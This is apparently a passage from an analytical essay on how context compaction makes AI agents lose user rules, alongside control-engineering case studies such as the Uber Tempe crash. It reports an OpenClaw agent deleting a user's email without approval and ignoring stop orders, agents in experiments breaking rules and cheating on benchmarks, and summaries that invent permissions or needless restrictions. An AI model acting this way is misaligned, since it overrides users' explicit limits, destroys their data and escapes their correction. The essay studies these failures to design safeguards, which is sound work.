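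After compaction, the model's input consists of the summary, any messages the harness has kept, and whatever arrives later. The next compaction summarises the previous summary, so an instruction lost in the first round stays lost unless someone repeats it or the agent comes across it again. The harness also has to write the summary before the next request arrives, so it cannot select the text that request will need.

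### A handover from an agent to itself

Compaction is a handover in which the same model usually writes the summary and then works from it. As when the autopilot of Sriwijaya Air 182 disengaged, whoever takes over may not learn about a restraint that had been preventing problems. Compaction responds only to length, so a short enough summary counts as a success even if it omits a rule.

A rule in the record affects the model only while the rule is part of the input. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "side constraint" for a rule that governs how an agent does a task but can be removed without changing the task's goal. If the goal is to suggest which emails to delete, "do nothing until I approve" is a side constraint. A summary that omits the constraint still describes a complete and sensible task, so nothing in it indicates the omission.

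Some rules hold even when the summary omits them. For example, training makes most models reluctant to disclose personal data, whatever the record contains. Many harnesses also keep the system prompt unchanged. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) placed the same rules in different parts of an agent's input and then compacted the record. Violations did not increase when the rules were in a preserved system message, but they rose by 50 percentage points when the rules came from a user's message, 45 from a memory entry and 33 from a tool's output.

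### The inbox incident of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email without permission. OpenClaw is an open-source program that people run on their own computers and connect to email and other services. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshots.

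Yue had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The screenshots show it running commands to delete old messages in bulk. At 6:00 PM she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. It continued until she ran to her computer and ended the processes.

Yue said that compaction had lost her instruction. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. The screenshots support her account of the deletions and her attempts to stop them, but she inferred the cause. She did not post the summary, which would have shown whether the instruction was still there. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a reply in which she mentions another possible cause.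 She had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something.

According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction not to act without approval. It replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", and said it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. But her question had just restated the instruction, so the agent could have given this answer even if the summary had dropped it. Her post reached nearly 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026), but wide coverage added little evidence. The AI Incident Database (2026) describes the incident as alleged and lists a single press report.

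A lost instruction would also not explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, since those were new. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told her OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". None of the messages in her screenshots consisted of that word alone.

### From a missing rule to a forbidden action

Wang and colleagues tested Yue's explanation by giving a similar task to an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The agent could list, read and delete emails, and the user told it not to act without approval. After 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the record, and the agent then received a scripted message such as "continue". The researchers ran 100 sessions, one for each combination of 20 random seeds and five such messages.

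The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8%), and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the rule (37%). The experiment used one model and only 20 seeds, so the percentages are rough, but it shows that the failure Yue described can happen.

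When the user repeated the rule right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. Similar errors may explain some of the 13 sessions, because repeating the rule does not correct the task description.

Chen tested seven models on nine rules, including a ban on sending email outside the company and a spending limit of $100. In each episode, the agent received a rule, did some harmless work and then got a request that would break it. A program checked the agent's tool call for violations, such as an email to an outside address. With the full record, the models broke no rules in 189 episodes. After compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of another 189. Without a rule, they did what the user asked in 47% of episodes, so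 compaction removed well over half of the rules' effect.

The rate of rule-breaking after compaction varied widely between models. It was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. Chen argues that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek broke rules in 59% of episodes after compaction and in 37% when it was never given them. With 27 episodes in each group, that difference is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be chance.

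Further tests indicate that the model breaks the rule because the rule is missing, not because the record is long. Chen tested GLM-5.1 in three of the four conditions that an interaction contrast would need. The model never broke the rule when it was visible in a long, uncompacted record. It broke the rule in 60% of cases when the summary omitted it, and never when the rule was put back into the same summary.

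Chen then let one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows the share of 15 episodes in which the agent broke the rule for each pair of models.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had seemed robust, but it broke the rules about half the time when it worked from another model's summary. Testing GLM only with its own summaries would not have revealed this. Chen concludes that violations depend on the model that writes the summary, not on the agent. The table supports a weaker claim, because average violation rates range from 9% to 60% across the three summary writers but also from 29% to 55% across the three agents.

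### Which instructions disappear

For a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints and inserted them into records of chats, tool use and online research, each about 100,000 tokens long. In the main test, they put each constraint at the start and stated that it applied for the rest of the session. The compaction methods they tested kept 17% of the constraints on average.

The researchers then gave a model a choice between two answers, one of which broke the constraint. After compaction it chose the acceptable answer about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. When they added the constraint after the summary, the model chose the acceptable answer 94% to 98% of the time.

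Summaries of 10,000-token tool-use records kept about 90% of the constraints, and the share fell as the records grew. The summaries stayed about the same length, so a longer record left less room for each instruction. Most compaction methods kept a constraint more often when it came late in the record. Calling the constraint important also helped somewhat, raising retention on tool-use records from 24% to 38% with the best open-weight method.

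Whether a summary keeps an instruction also depends on what the instruction is about. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real sessions between people and a programming agent and extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction. The next summary lost 6.2% of the instructions about features to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

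Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary tends to keep the information it needs to continue the task. It needs a description of what to build, but it can continue without a record of which files the user told it not to touch. Wang and colleagues likewise found that summaries were least likely to include instructions about how to work.

Chen also found that compaction raised violations by 50 points for rules specific to one organisation, but by only six for general safety norms. A model cannot learn a company's $100 purchase limit from its training, but it has probably learned not to disclose someone's social security number. Safety tests that use only general norms will therefore miss most of the increase in violations.

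### Why benchmark scores hardly change

Salle and colleagues gave agents long jobs from three benchmarks: reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs and training small language models. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. On average, the two GPT models they tested compacted the record 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold and no more than about twice at the highest.

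For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the scores barely changed with the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored about 0.60 on the research papers at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above but 0.38 at 160,000. Its scores did not drop in the same way when it rebuilt programs. On the training tasks, the scores varied too much to support a conclusion.

The summaries dropped rules even though the prompt for them explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The task of rebuilding a program came with three rules against cheating: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. The average number left out per summary was 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

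Some of the increase from the first summary to the tenth may arise because models that compact more often contribute more of the late summaries. But the loss should also accumulate, because each summary builds on the last. In a separate test by Chen, violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

Benchmarks of this kind have a fixed goal and give the agent a disk that keeps its files. After compaction, the agent can reread its files to recover most of what the summary left out. This is another case of masking, because the files compensate for a poor summary and the score stays normal. The rules against cheating were only in the first message, so the agent could not recover them from its files. A test suite that checks whether the rebuilt program works also will not measure whether the agent followed the rules.

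In these runs, agents started cheating before the first compaction, so the study does not show that losing the rules made them cheat. Salle and colleagues point out that the cheating could even have caused the loss, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to repeat it in a summary.

### Why the estimates differ

The studies agree that summaries lose rules, but their estimates of how many survive range from about a fifth to almost nine tenths.

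| Study | Instructions and records | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Inserted constraints, records of about 100,000 tokens | 17% on average |
| Wang and colleagues | 126 constraints from real software issues | At most 28.6% |
| Chen | Rules for simulated office agents | 23% with summaries of 15 words, 88% with 300 |
| Salle and colleagues | Three rules against cheating, first summary | About 69% |
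| Salle and colleagues | 269 instructions from real programming sessions | 81% |

Chen's figures show that the length limit alone can produce most of this range. The main experiment used a tight limit, so its 30% violation rate may overstate violations in a harness that allows long summaries. The models also differ. Wang and colleagues mostly tested open-weight models. The one commercial model they tried, GPT-5.4-mini, kept 6.7% to 98% of the constraints, depending on the setting.

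The artificial records probably lower the estimates further. Wang and colleagues built each chat record by joining about 128 separate conversations on similar topics. By the last conversation, a summary writer could assume that a rule from the first was out of date, even though it was explicitly meant for the whole session. In real programming sessions, many instructions describe the product itself and come up again as the work proceeds. The 81% figure is therefore the best guide to ordinary programming with an agent, but summaries kept only about 63% of the prohibitions in those sessions.

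These estimates also cover only text, and a lost rule does harm only if the agent later has a reason to break it. Chen created such a reason in every episode. Real sessions may rarely contain one, but when they do, someone can lose an inbox because a single sentence is missing.

The measurements are uncertain because language models usually judged whether a summary had kept an instruction. In the real programming sessions, one judge marked 19% of the instructions as missing, and a judge from another model family marked 24.5%.

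### Rules and permissions that nobody gave

A summary can also add a rule or permission that was never in the record. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested for such additions in summaries by small open-weight models working on invented record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks. Each task had a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do. After compaction, the agent got only the system prompt and the summary, without the user's original request, so it probably depended on the summary more than most commercial agents do.

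In new runs on tasks not used in development, unsupported restrictions appeared in 1.2% of the summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b. Unsupported permissions appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. These rates may be underestimates, because the two copies of one AI model that read the summaries saw only those a simple program had flagged. Chu also labelled 60 items by hand and agreed with the AI labels on 78% of them.

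False permissions often came from an approval that someone had withdrawn, or from a remark by a person with no authority to approve anything. In one case, a man approved renaming a folder and then withdrew his approval, but the summary reported only a condition on the approval, not its withdrawal. The agent renamed the folder in two of four runs. Leaving out the withdrawal created a false permission, so omissions can cause both lost and invented instructions.

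To measure the effect of these false permissions, Chu restored the environment to the moment of compaction, replaced them with neutral filler and ran the agent again. The agent then took unauthorised actions in 7 of 120 runs, down from 24, and in a later set in 11 of 48, down from 17. The first result comes from pooling two sets after the fact, and the second is too small to be conclusive.

The evidence on false restrictions is weaker still. In the test Chu planned in advance, agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and in 119 with the filler, a difference that could easily be chance. The drop was larger in a follow-up, from 121 to 106 of 156 runs, but it depended heavily on a few tasks.

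Many of the false restrictions arose because the system prompt included the sentence "Some actions need approval" without listing the actions, so the models guessed. Chu replaced it with a sentence limiting approval to actions named in the rules or the user's request. Unsupported restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% of summaries on the development tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on the other tasks. Agents asked for the approvals they really needed about as often as before. The new wording works only if somebody has written down every required approval.

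### Carrying rules over word for word

The most direct remedy is to exempt rules from summarising. Chen's version stores each rule separately and inserts its exact words after every compaction. None of the seven models broke a rule with this version. The stored text took about 47 tokens, a tiny part of a long record. The agents also completed 99% of similar but permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, so repeating the rule did not make them refuse too often.

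The harness first has to find the rules, which is easier in an experiment with one clearly stated rule than in a long conversation. Wang and colleagues use a second, small model to read each user message and copy any constraint into a register. The harness then adds the register to the summary. This kept 90% to 95% of the constraints and raised the share of acceptable answers from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Asking the summary writer to look for constraints was much less effective and kept under 40% of them on the chat records.

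However, the register covers only the user's messages, so it would miss a company policy that the agent had read in a document. Neither method can copy a rule that the user implied but never stated. The register also has to change when the user gives or withdraws permission, because an outdated rule is wrong even if it is copied word for word. And agents sometimes break a rule that is in their input, as in the 13 sessions with deletions after a reminder.

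### Keeping rules outside the record

Operators can put permanent rules in the system prompt, if their harness preserves it. OpenClaw also has a memory file, and after the inbox incident the agent said it had written Yue's rule there. Tom's Hardware says the file's contents effectively survive compaction. But a rule on disk affects the model only when the harness puts it back into the input. In Chen's experiment, memory entries that had become part of the ordinary record were almost as vulnerable as a user's messages.

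Saving the whole record to disk is not a good substitute. Salle and colleagues did this and told the agent where to find the file. It did not improve benchmark scores, and it lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers from 0.38 to about 0.24. They did not report whether it preserved any rules. An agent can look up a detail it knows is missing, but it has no particular reason to search for a prohibition its summary does not mention.

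### Checking the summary

A harness could check each new summary against the original record for missing rules and false permissions before the agent continues. This check would need a reliable judge, and the disagreements among the judges in these studies suggest that current language models would miss some errors.

The check would also have to remove false sentences, because adding the correct ones is not enough. Chu inserted a false approval into summaries, and agents took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. When the harness added the true permissions but left the false approval in place, agents still took it in 42. The number fell to one when filler replaced the false approval.

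Corrections can also have side effects. In two sets of runs, replacing a false restriction with the true permission reduced needless requests for confirmation but increased other rule violations, from 8 to 18 of 148 runs in one set and from 10 to 26 of 148 in the other. In two other sets, violations hardly changed. Chu therefore recommends tracking violations when testing such a check.

### Enforcing rules in the tools

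The tools can enforce some rules themselves. A deletion tool could run only after the user presses a button, so it would still require approval if the summary dropped the instruction to ask. The program that graded Chen's episodes detected an outside email address or an excessive purchase from the tool call alone. A harness could run the same kind of test before it carries out the call.

An AI agent's permission to act must not come from a summary. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) show that a permission check that reads the user's request can treat a summary as that request, even when neither the check nor the summarizer malfunctions. They propose giving the check only the user's own words, copied unchanged.

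Enforcement suits actions that are easy to recognise and hard to undo, such as deleting, paying or sending. It is much less suitable for instructions about how to work, such as "understand the existing design before you change it", which are among those that summaries lose most often. For these, it is better to carry over the exact words, even though the model may not always follow them.

Tools that refuse requests can also cause errors in the next summary. Of the 76 false restrictions that Chu examined in two sets of runs, 59 came from records in which the system had rejected a request. Typically, the agent had asked to publish to the wrong place, and the summary recorded that refusal as a general need for approval. Removing the false sentence made little difference, because the agent still had no information about where it was allowed to publish. Stating the permitted place reduced the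 number of runs in which the agent asked for confirmation from 197 to 48 of 236, so when a tool blocks an action, its refusal message should probably include what is allowed.

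## How interactions are found before, during and after a handover

Summer Yue's agent worked well for weeks on a test inbox that was too small to trigger compaction. A trial can reveal an interaction only if all the components involved are active and have something to react to. Engineers therefore also look for interactions on paper before a system runs, monitor it while it runs, prepare for handovers between controllers, and reconstruct failures afterwards. Each method requires some knowledge of the system and misses some interactions.

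### Two energy savers that waste energy

Web server operators can save electricity in quiet hours by switching some servers off or by running them all more slowly, because a slower processor uses much less power. In *Integrating Adaptive Components*, Heo, Henriksson and colleagues (2007) combined automatic versions of both methods. Each method saved energy on its own, but together they conflicted and increased consumption.

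In an invented example, a company has ten servers and enough work to keep two of them fully busy at full speed. A server running at a fraction f of full speed uses 100 + 100·f³ watts. Controller A slows the servers until they are 80% busy, and controller B adds a server whenever they are more than 70% busy.

With B alone, the servers run at full speed. Two servers would be 100% busy and three are 67% busy, so B stops at three, which use 600 W.

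When A is switched on, the three servers are less busy than its target, so it slows them to 83% of full speed. They are now 80% busy, so B adds a fourth. All four are then 60% busy, so A slows them until they are 80% busy again, and B adds a fifth. With n servers, the speed always settles at 2.5/n of full speed, and the total power is 100n + 1,562.5/n² watts.

| Servers on | Speed set by A | Total power |
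|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 474 W |
| 4 | 63% | 498 W |
| 6 | 42% | 643 W |
| 8 | 31% | 824 W |
| 10 | 25% | 1,016 W |

The cycle ends only because all ten of the company's servers are already on. Together, the two controls use 69% more power than B alone, and nearly all of it goes to keeping the ten servers on. The first arrangement they passed through, three servers at 83% speed, used the least power.

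Raising B's threshold from 70% to 85% would stop the climb at three servers, but the two controls could still waste power when demand falls. Suppose B also switches servers off when they are not busy enough. If the work halves, A slows the three servers until they are 80% busy again, which is too busy for B to switch one off. Two servers could do the work with 249 W, but all three stay on and use 322 W.

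### Checking the signs of loops

Heo and colleagues looked for such conflicts with a method they call adaptation graph analysis. Abdelzaher (2008) explains it in the lecture slides *Energy Management and Adaptive Behavior*. The engineer draws an arrow from each quantity to every quantity it affects. An arrow gets a plus if the two quantities move in the same direction and a minus if they move in opposite directions. Multiplying the signs around a loop gives the sign of the loop. A negative loop counteracts a change, and a positive one reinforces it.

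In one of Abdelzaher's examples, a server has a speed controller and an admission controller, which turns requests away when replies take too long. One loop runs through both:

- more admitted requests make the server busier (plus);
- a busier server makes the speed controller raise the speed (plus);
- a higher speed shortens the delay (minus);
- a longer delay makes the admission controller admit fewer requests (minus).

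The two minus signs cancel, so the feedback loop through both controllers is positive. In a quiet period, the speed controller slows the server, replies take longer, the admission controller turns requests away, and the server becomes even less busy. Testing each controller separately would not reveal the problem because each one's own loop is negative.

Bristol's relative gain requires the size of every effect, whereas this method requires only the direction, which engineers often know even for complicated software. However, this method can't distinguish a strong effect from a negligible one, or a fast one from a slow one.

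The sign rule also ignores targets, which matter in the server farm. Abdelzaher's graph for the two energy policies has only negative loops, so by the sign rule alone the combination would be acceptable. He still marks it as potentially unstable, because both policies act on the same delay. The invented example has the same structure. More speed and more servers both make the machines less busy, so both loops are negative, but no setting can keep the servers both 80% busy and less than 70% busy. The controllers counteract each other until one reaches its limit. An engineer using this method should therefore also list every quantity that more than one controller regulates.

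As a remedy, Heo and colleagues propose co-adaptation, in which one shared module chooses both settings to serve a common goal, such as using the least energy for an acceptable delay. At the best combination, saving a little more energy adds the same delay whichever setting is changed. The module estimates this trade-off for each setting from regular measurements and adjusts the one furthest from that balance, so it does not need an accurate model of the servers.

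On a farm of 17 servers running a standard simulation of an online shop, co-adaptation cut energy use by more than 50% when the load was not high, and delays stayed acceptable. It did best in Abdelzaher's comparison, which included the two policies running together without coordination. Much of the saving may still come from switching off idle machines, which one policy could do alone. Co-adaptation also requires somebody with authority over both controllers, which is unlikely if the controllers come from different suppliers.

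### Two features on one telephone line

Telephone engineers ran into a similar problem, called feature interaction, when they began adding optional services to ordinary lines. Researchers have held workshops on it since 1992. Suppose a customer has both call waiting and call forwarding. The first call causes no trouble, but if a second arrives while the customer is still talking, call waiting should alert the customer and call forwarding should send the call to another number. Each service is correct according to its own description, and the result may depend on which program reacts first.

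Engineers use pairwise testing to look for these conflicts systematically. They write down what each feature should do for each event, install two features together, and run through the events. They look for an event to which the features respond differently, or an outcome that violates a guarantee of either feature. With 20 features there are 190 pairs, which is manageable, but pairwise testing doesn't cover any of the 1,140 groups of three.

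Twenty more tests, which pair each feature with a second copy of itself, are worth adding. Two lines that forward their calls to each other can pass a call back and forth forever, even though call forwarding works correctly on one line. The race condition in Amazon's address system also required two copies of the same program.

Interacting features can also belong to different customers. Suppose a parent blocks calls from the family telephone to an expensive number, and a friend forwards his own calls to that number. A child who calls the friend from the family telephone will reach the blocked number. Engineers who test pairs of features on a single line will miss this interaction. Even after they find a conflict, someone has to decide how the system should handle the call, because a caller could reasonably expect either treatment.

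### Analysing who controls what

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and works backwards. Safety engineers have used it for years in industries where failures can kill. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing which part gives commands to which and what information comes back.
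3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe. It might be missing, come when it should not, come at the wrong time, or last too long or too briefly.
4. Look for reasons why a controller might behave that way, including a false picture of the situation.

For Yue's agent, the loss is her email, and the dangerous state is that the agent can delete messages without her approval. The delete command is unsafe whenever she has not approved it. Step 4 then asks how the model knows whether she has, and the answer is that after compaction it relies on a summary. The analysis leads to the weak point without anyone having to assume that a part is broken. (Finding it is of course much easier when one already knows what happened.)

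System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) needs a good description of who controls what, but no equations. Its findings depend on the analysts' imagination. For example, an analyst who doesn't think to ask how an instruction reaches the model will not find the missing instruction. STPA also doesn't give the probability of the problems it finds.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapted the method to AI. They point out that a system can become dangerous even if every AI in it operates exactly as its developers trained it to. They wrote a set of prompts to help analysts find causes specific to AI, and tried them on an example in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chats. This demonstration can't show whether the prompts help analysts find dangers they would otherwise miss.

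The framework so far covers one simple control structure in ordinary operation. Barrett and colleagues have not yet fully dealt with systems that contain several AI agents, have no single controller, or divide control between a person and an AI. Based on the aircraft and cloud cases, I expect most problems to arise in those systems.

### Alarms on the size of a correction

Operators of a running system can counter masking by setting alarms on the size of a correction. In the server example, the machines stay 80% busy while their number climbs from three to ten, so an alarm on how busy they are would never sound. An alarm set at six servers would sound early in the climb.

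Such an alarm can give weeks of warning. Suppose a cooling fan runs at 40% of its maximum speed while dust gradually blocks its filter. To hold the temperature, the controller has to raise the fan speed by two percentage points a week. The temperature starts to rise only when the fan reaches its maximum, after 30 weeks. An alarm at 80% fan speed sounds after 20 weeks, which leaves ten weeks to clean the filter. In general, the warning time is the distance from the alarm to the limit, divided by the rate at which the correction grows, so the method works best for slow faults.

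A hot day can also cause a false alarm. If the heat adds 15 points to the fan speed, the alarm can sound in the thirteenth week, when the filter still has months left. Comparing the fan with others in the same room would help distinguish heat, which affects them all, from dust in one filter.

To set the alarm, engineers need to know the normal size of the correction and its limit. Shaw addresses the limit when she says that designers of adaptive software should ask which outside disturbances are possible and whether the controller's inputs can compensate for them. If two controllers share the work, an alarm on each may not be enough. An overheating computer can speed up its fan and slow down its processor, and together these corrections may hide a serious fault while each stays well below its limit.

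A program can also intervene by itself. *Performance composability* (Heo, 2011) describes AdaptGuard, which looks for self-reinforcing cycles in a running system without needing a model of it in advance. When it finds one, it disconnects the controller responsible and replaces it with a conservative fixed setting. Heo added it to sign analysis because a correct graph can go out of date. A routine software update may change how a component behaves, or a rare situation may trigger undocumented behaviour. One test case was an unexpected interaction between an admission controller and a Linux mechanism that stops incoming network traffic from taking up all of a computer's processing time.

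The cautious setting avoids preserving an extreme output from the runaway. But AdaptGuard looks for self-reinforcing cycles, so it would not detect steady compensation for a worn part.

### Matching outputs before a switch

A controller that takes over needs a suitable starting point. Engineers call a switch without a jolt a bumpless transfer. Take a controller whose output is

u = K·e + I

where e is the current error, K is the gain and I is the running total of past errors. An operator has been controlling a heating valve by hand and has set it to 50%. The temperature is 4 degrees below the target and K is 2, so the first term is 8. For the output to start at 50, I must be 42. If I still has yesterday's value of 20, the valve will jump from 50% to 28% as soon as the operator switches to automatic, although the room is already too cold.

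Åström and Murray describe an extra feedback path that keeps a controller's integral term (I) at the right value while a person is in charge. The path uses only the current output and error, so it can't be used to check whether the setting was a good one. The thrust lock on Air France 447 matched outputs perfectly, but it preserved a setting that was meant to be temporary.

A complete handover includes the target, the size of any correction, the reason for it if anyone knows, and whether the setting is temporary. Because a person has no running total that a machine can preset, the closest substitute is to show them the correction before the switch, as US aviation guidance recommends for autopilots near their limits.

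### Switching components off on purpose

Operators can rehearse a disengagement by switching off one component at a time while the rest keep running. A system with ten components needs only ten such tests. The tests can reveal that a controller works only because another one is on. A negative relative gain is a warning sign of this dependence.

In the server example, switching off controller A when all ten servers are on returns them to full speed, and power use jumps from 1,016 W to 2,000 W. If the building's supply can't deliver that much, it is better to find out in a planned test. Switching off B at the same point changes nothing, because B has already added every server it could. If B had been switched off with only three servers running, the system would have coped until demand exceeded what three could handle.

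Testing what happens when a component is switched off proves little if conditions are calm. The operator should also apply a disturbance, such as a rise in demand, while the component is making a substantial correction. A driver who practises switching off cruise control in a car with good brakes doesn't learn how the car will behave when a brake drags. The test should also cover switching the component back on, which can cause problems if work has piled up in the meantime.

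These rehearsals need a safe way to restore the component, and people ready to take over. For an aircraft or a power station, they are often run in a simulator, which can reveal only the interactions its builders included. Testing one component at a time also misses failures that occur only when two are off together, and a system with ten components has 45 possible pairs.

### Replaying the record with a component removed

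After a failure, investigators can rerun the recorded inputs through the system with one component left out. Here are the results for an hour of steady demand on the ten invented servers, which all start at full speed. B can switch off servers it does not need.

| Components in the replay | Servers at the end | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 at 25% speed | 1,016 W |
| Only A | 10 at 25% speed | 1,016 W |
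| Only B | 3 at full speed | 600 W |
| Neither | 10 at full speed | 2,000 W |

An investigator who removes only one component at a time would see only the first three rows. Removing B changes nothing and removing A saves 416 W, so A looks like the culprit and B looks useless. A factorial experiment would also include the last row, which corrects this impression by showing that each controller saves a lot of energy alone.

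(With both controllers on, the result depends on how quickly each one acts. The first row assumes that A slows the ten servers before B has switched any off.)

Replay needs a record of everything the components received, not just a log of their outputs. Even with that record, once the altered system does something different, the rest of the recording describes events that might not have happened. For example, if a car brakes earlier, the pedestrian in front of it may react differently. From that point on, investigators need a model of the surroundings, and the accuracy of their answer depends on that model.

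### The Uber crash in Tempe

Designers can avoid conflicts between two controllers by letting only one of them act. Uber did this in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The NTSB found that the car, a modified Volvo XC90, still had Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. These features worked when a person was driving and switched off automatically when Uber's system was.

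Volvo and Uber had two reasons for switching off Volvo's system. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals. The brakes also had no rule for choosing between commands if both systems sent one. Both were real interaction risks, and switching off Volvo's system removed them.

Uber's system was then responsible for emergencies, but it delayed its response for one second after detecting one, to avoid violent braking after false alarms. It did not alert the human operator when that second began, although it relied on her to take over. If braking within the system's braking limits could no longer prevent a collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

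The table compares the record of Uber's system with Volvo's later simulations of its own.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system, as recorded | Volvo's system, as simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian, classifies her as a vehicle | – |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, expects it to stay still | – |
| 2.5 | Expects the bicycle to continue along the next lane | Warns the driver |
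| 1.5 | Sees an unknown object, plans to steer around it | – |
| 1.4 | – | Starts braking |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, holds back for a second | – |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert, plans a gentle slowdown | – |

Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and direction. Emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them, because the car arrived later and she had time to walk clear. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash.

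These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulations assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the system's limit for handling pedestrians, when the simulated braking began. Even so, the system would probably have made the impact much slower. In a draft of its conclusions, the NTSB wrote that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of safety redundancy.

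Allowing only one controller also did not prevent interactions inside that controller. Uber's system repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, and it often predicted that an object with no history would not move. Revising a classification and using it to predict a path are both sensible, but together they kept the system from recognizing that she had been walking steadily across the road for several seconds.

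The limits on braking had a similar effect. Uber limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Even without the one-second pause, it could have slowed the car by only about 8 mph in that time.

The operator was the last safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the final six seconds. Uber had used two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person. It rarely checked whether its operators were watching the road.

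Within nine months of the crash, Uber had made its system work alongside Volvo's emergency braking, which stayed on when testing resumed in December 2018. Engineers had moved Uber's radars to another frequency and worked out which system's braking command should take priority when. Uber also dropped the one-second pause and kept an object's history when the software reclassified it. It reported no increase in false alarms, though it was now testing at no more than 25 mph. In Uber's simulation, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash, so the company could have protected the pedestrian in more than one way.

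### Trials on language-model systems

AI developers have little guidance on this subject. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York asks developers, in *Controlling interactions between components*, to identify and manage unsafe interactions. The document lists no ways to demonstrate that they have done so, only the words "To be determined".

The strongest results on language models concern handovers, where Chen prevented every violation by copying the rules word for word. This resembles passing on the state in a control system, except that nobody can calculate the right starting value for a paragraph of text.

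Replay has also worked to some extent, as in Chu's reruns without the false permissions. It is harder with language models than with servers because a model can produce different outputs from the same input, so investigators have to run each version many times.

Anthropic ran a disengagement test by removing single lines from a system prompt, and found a loss that earlier tests had missed. Liu's factorial experiments on agents gave less certain results. Researchers have used STPA to analyze AI systems, including in two 2025 studies by Mylius and Ayvali that Barrett and colleagues cite, but the method produces a list of possible causes, which is hard to score. The measured results for sign analysis come from web servers.

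At least a rough sign analysis is possible for compaction. Compaction shortens the agent's record, which is a negative loop. It also drops details, so the agent rereads its files. This lengthens the record and brings the next compaction closer, which is a positive loop. The analysis identifies both loops but not which is stronger.

Counting the tokens an agent rereads after compaction can reveal a poor summary while the agent's results still look normal. Suppose compaction starts at 100,000 tokens and leaves a summary of 10,000. An agent that rereads 30,000 tokens of files has 60,000 left for new work before the next compaction. If it needs to reread 90,000, it will trigger another compaction before it has done anything new. A harness could record the number of reread tokens after every compaction and raise an alarm when it grows, although this would not detect a prohibition that the summary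 left out.
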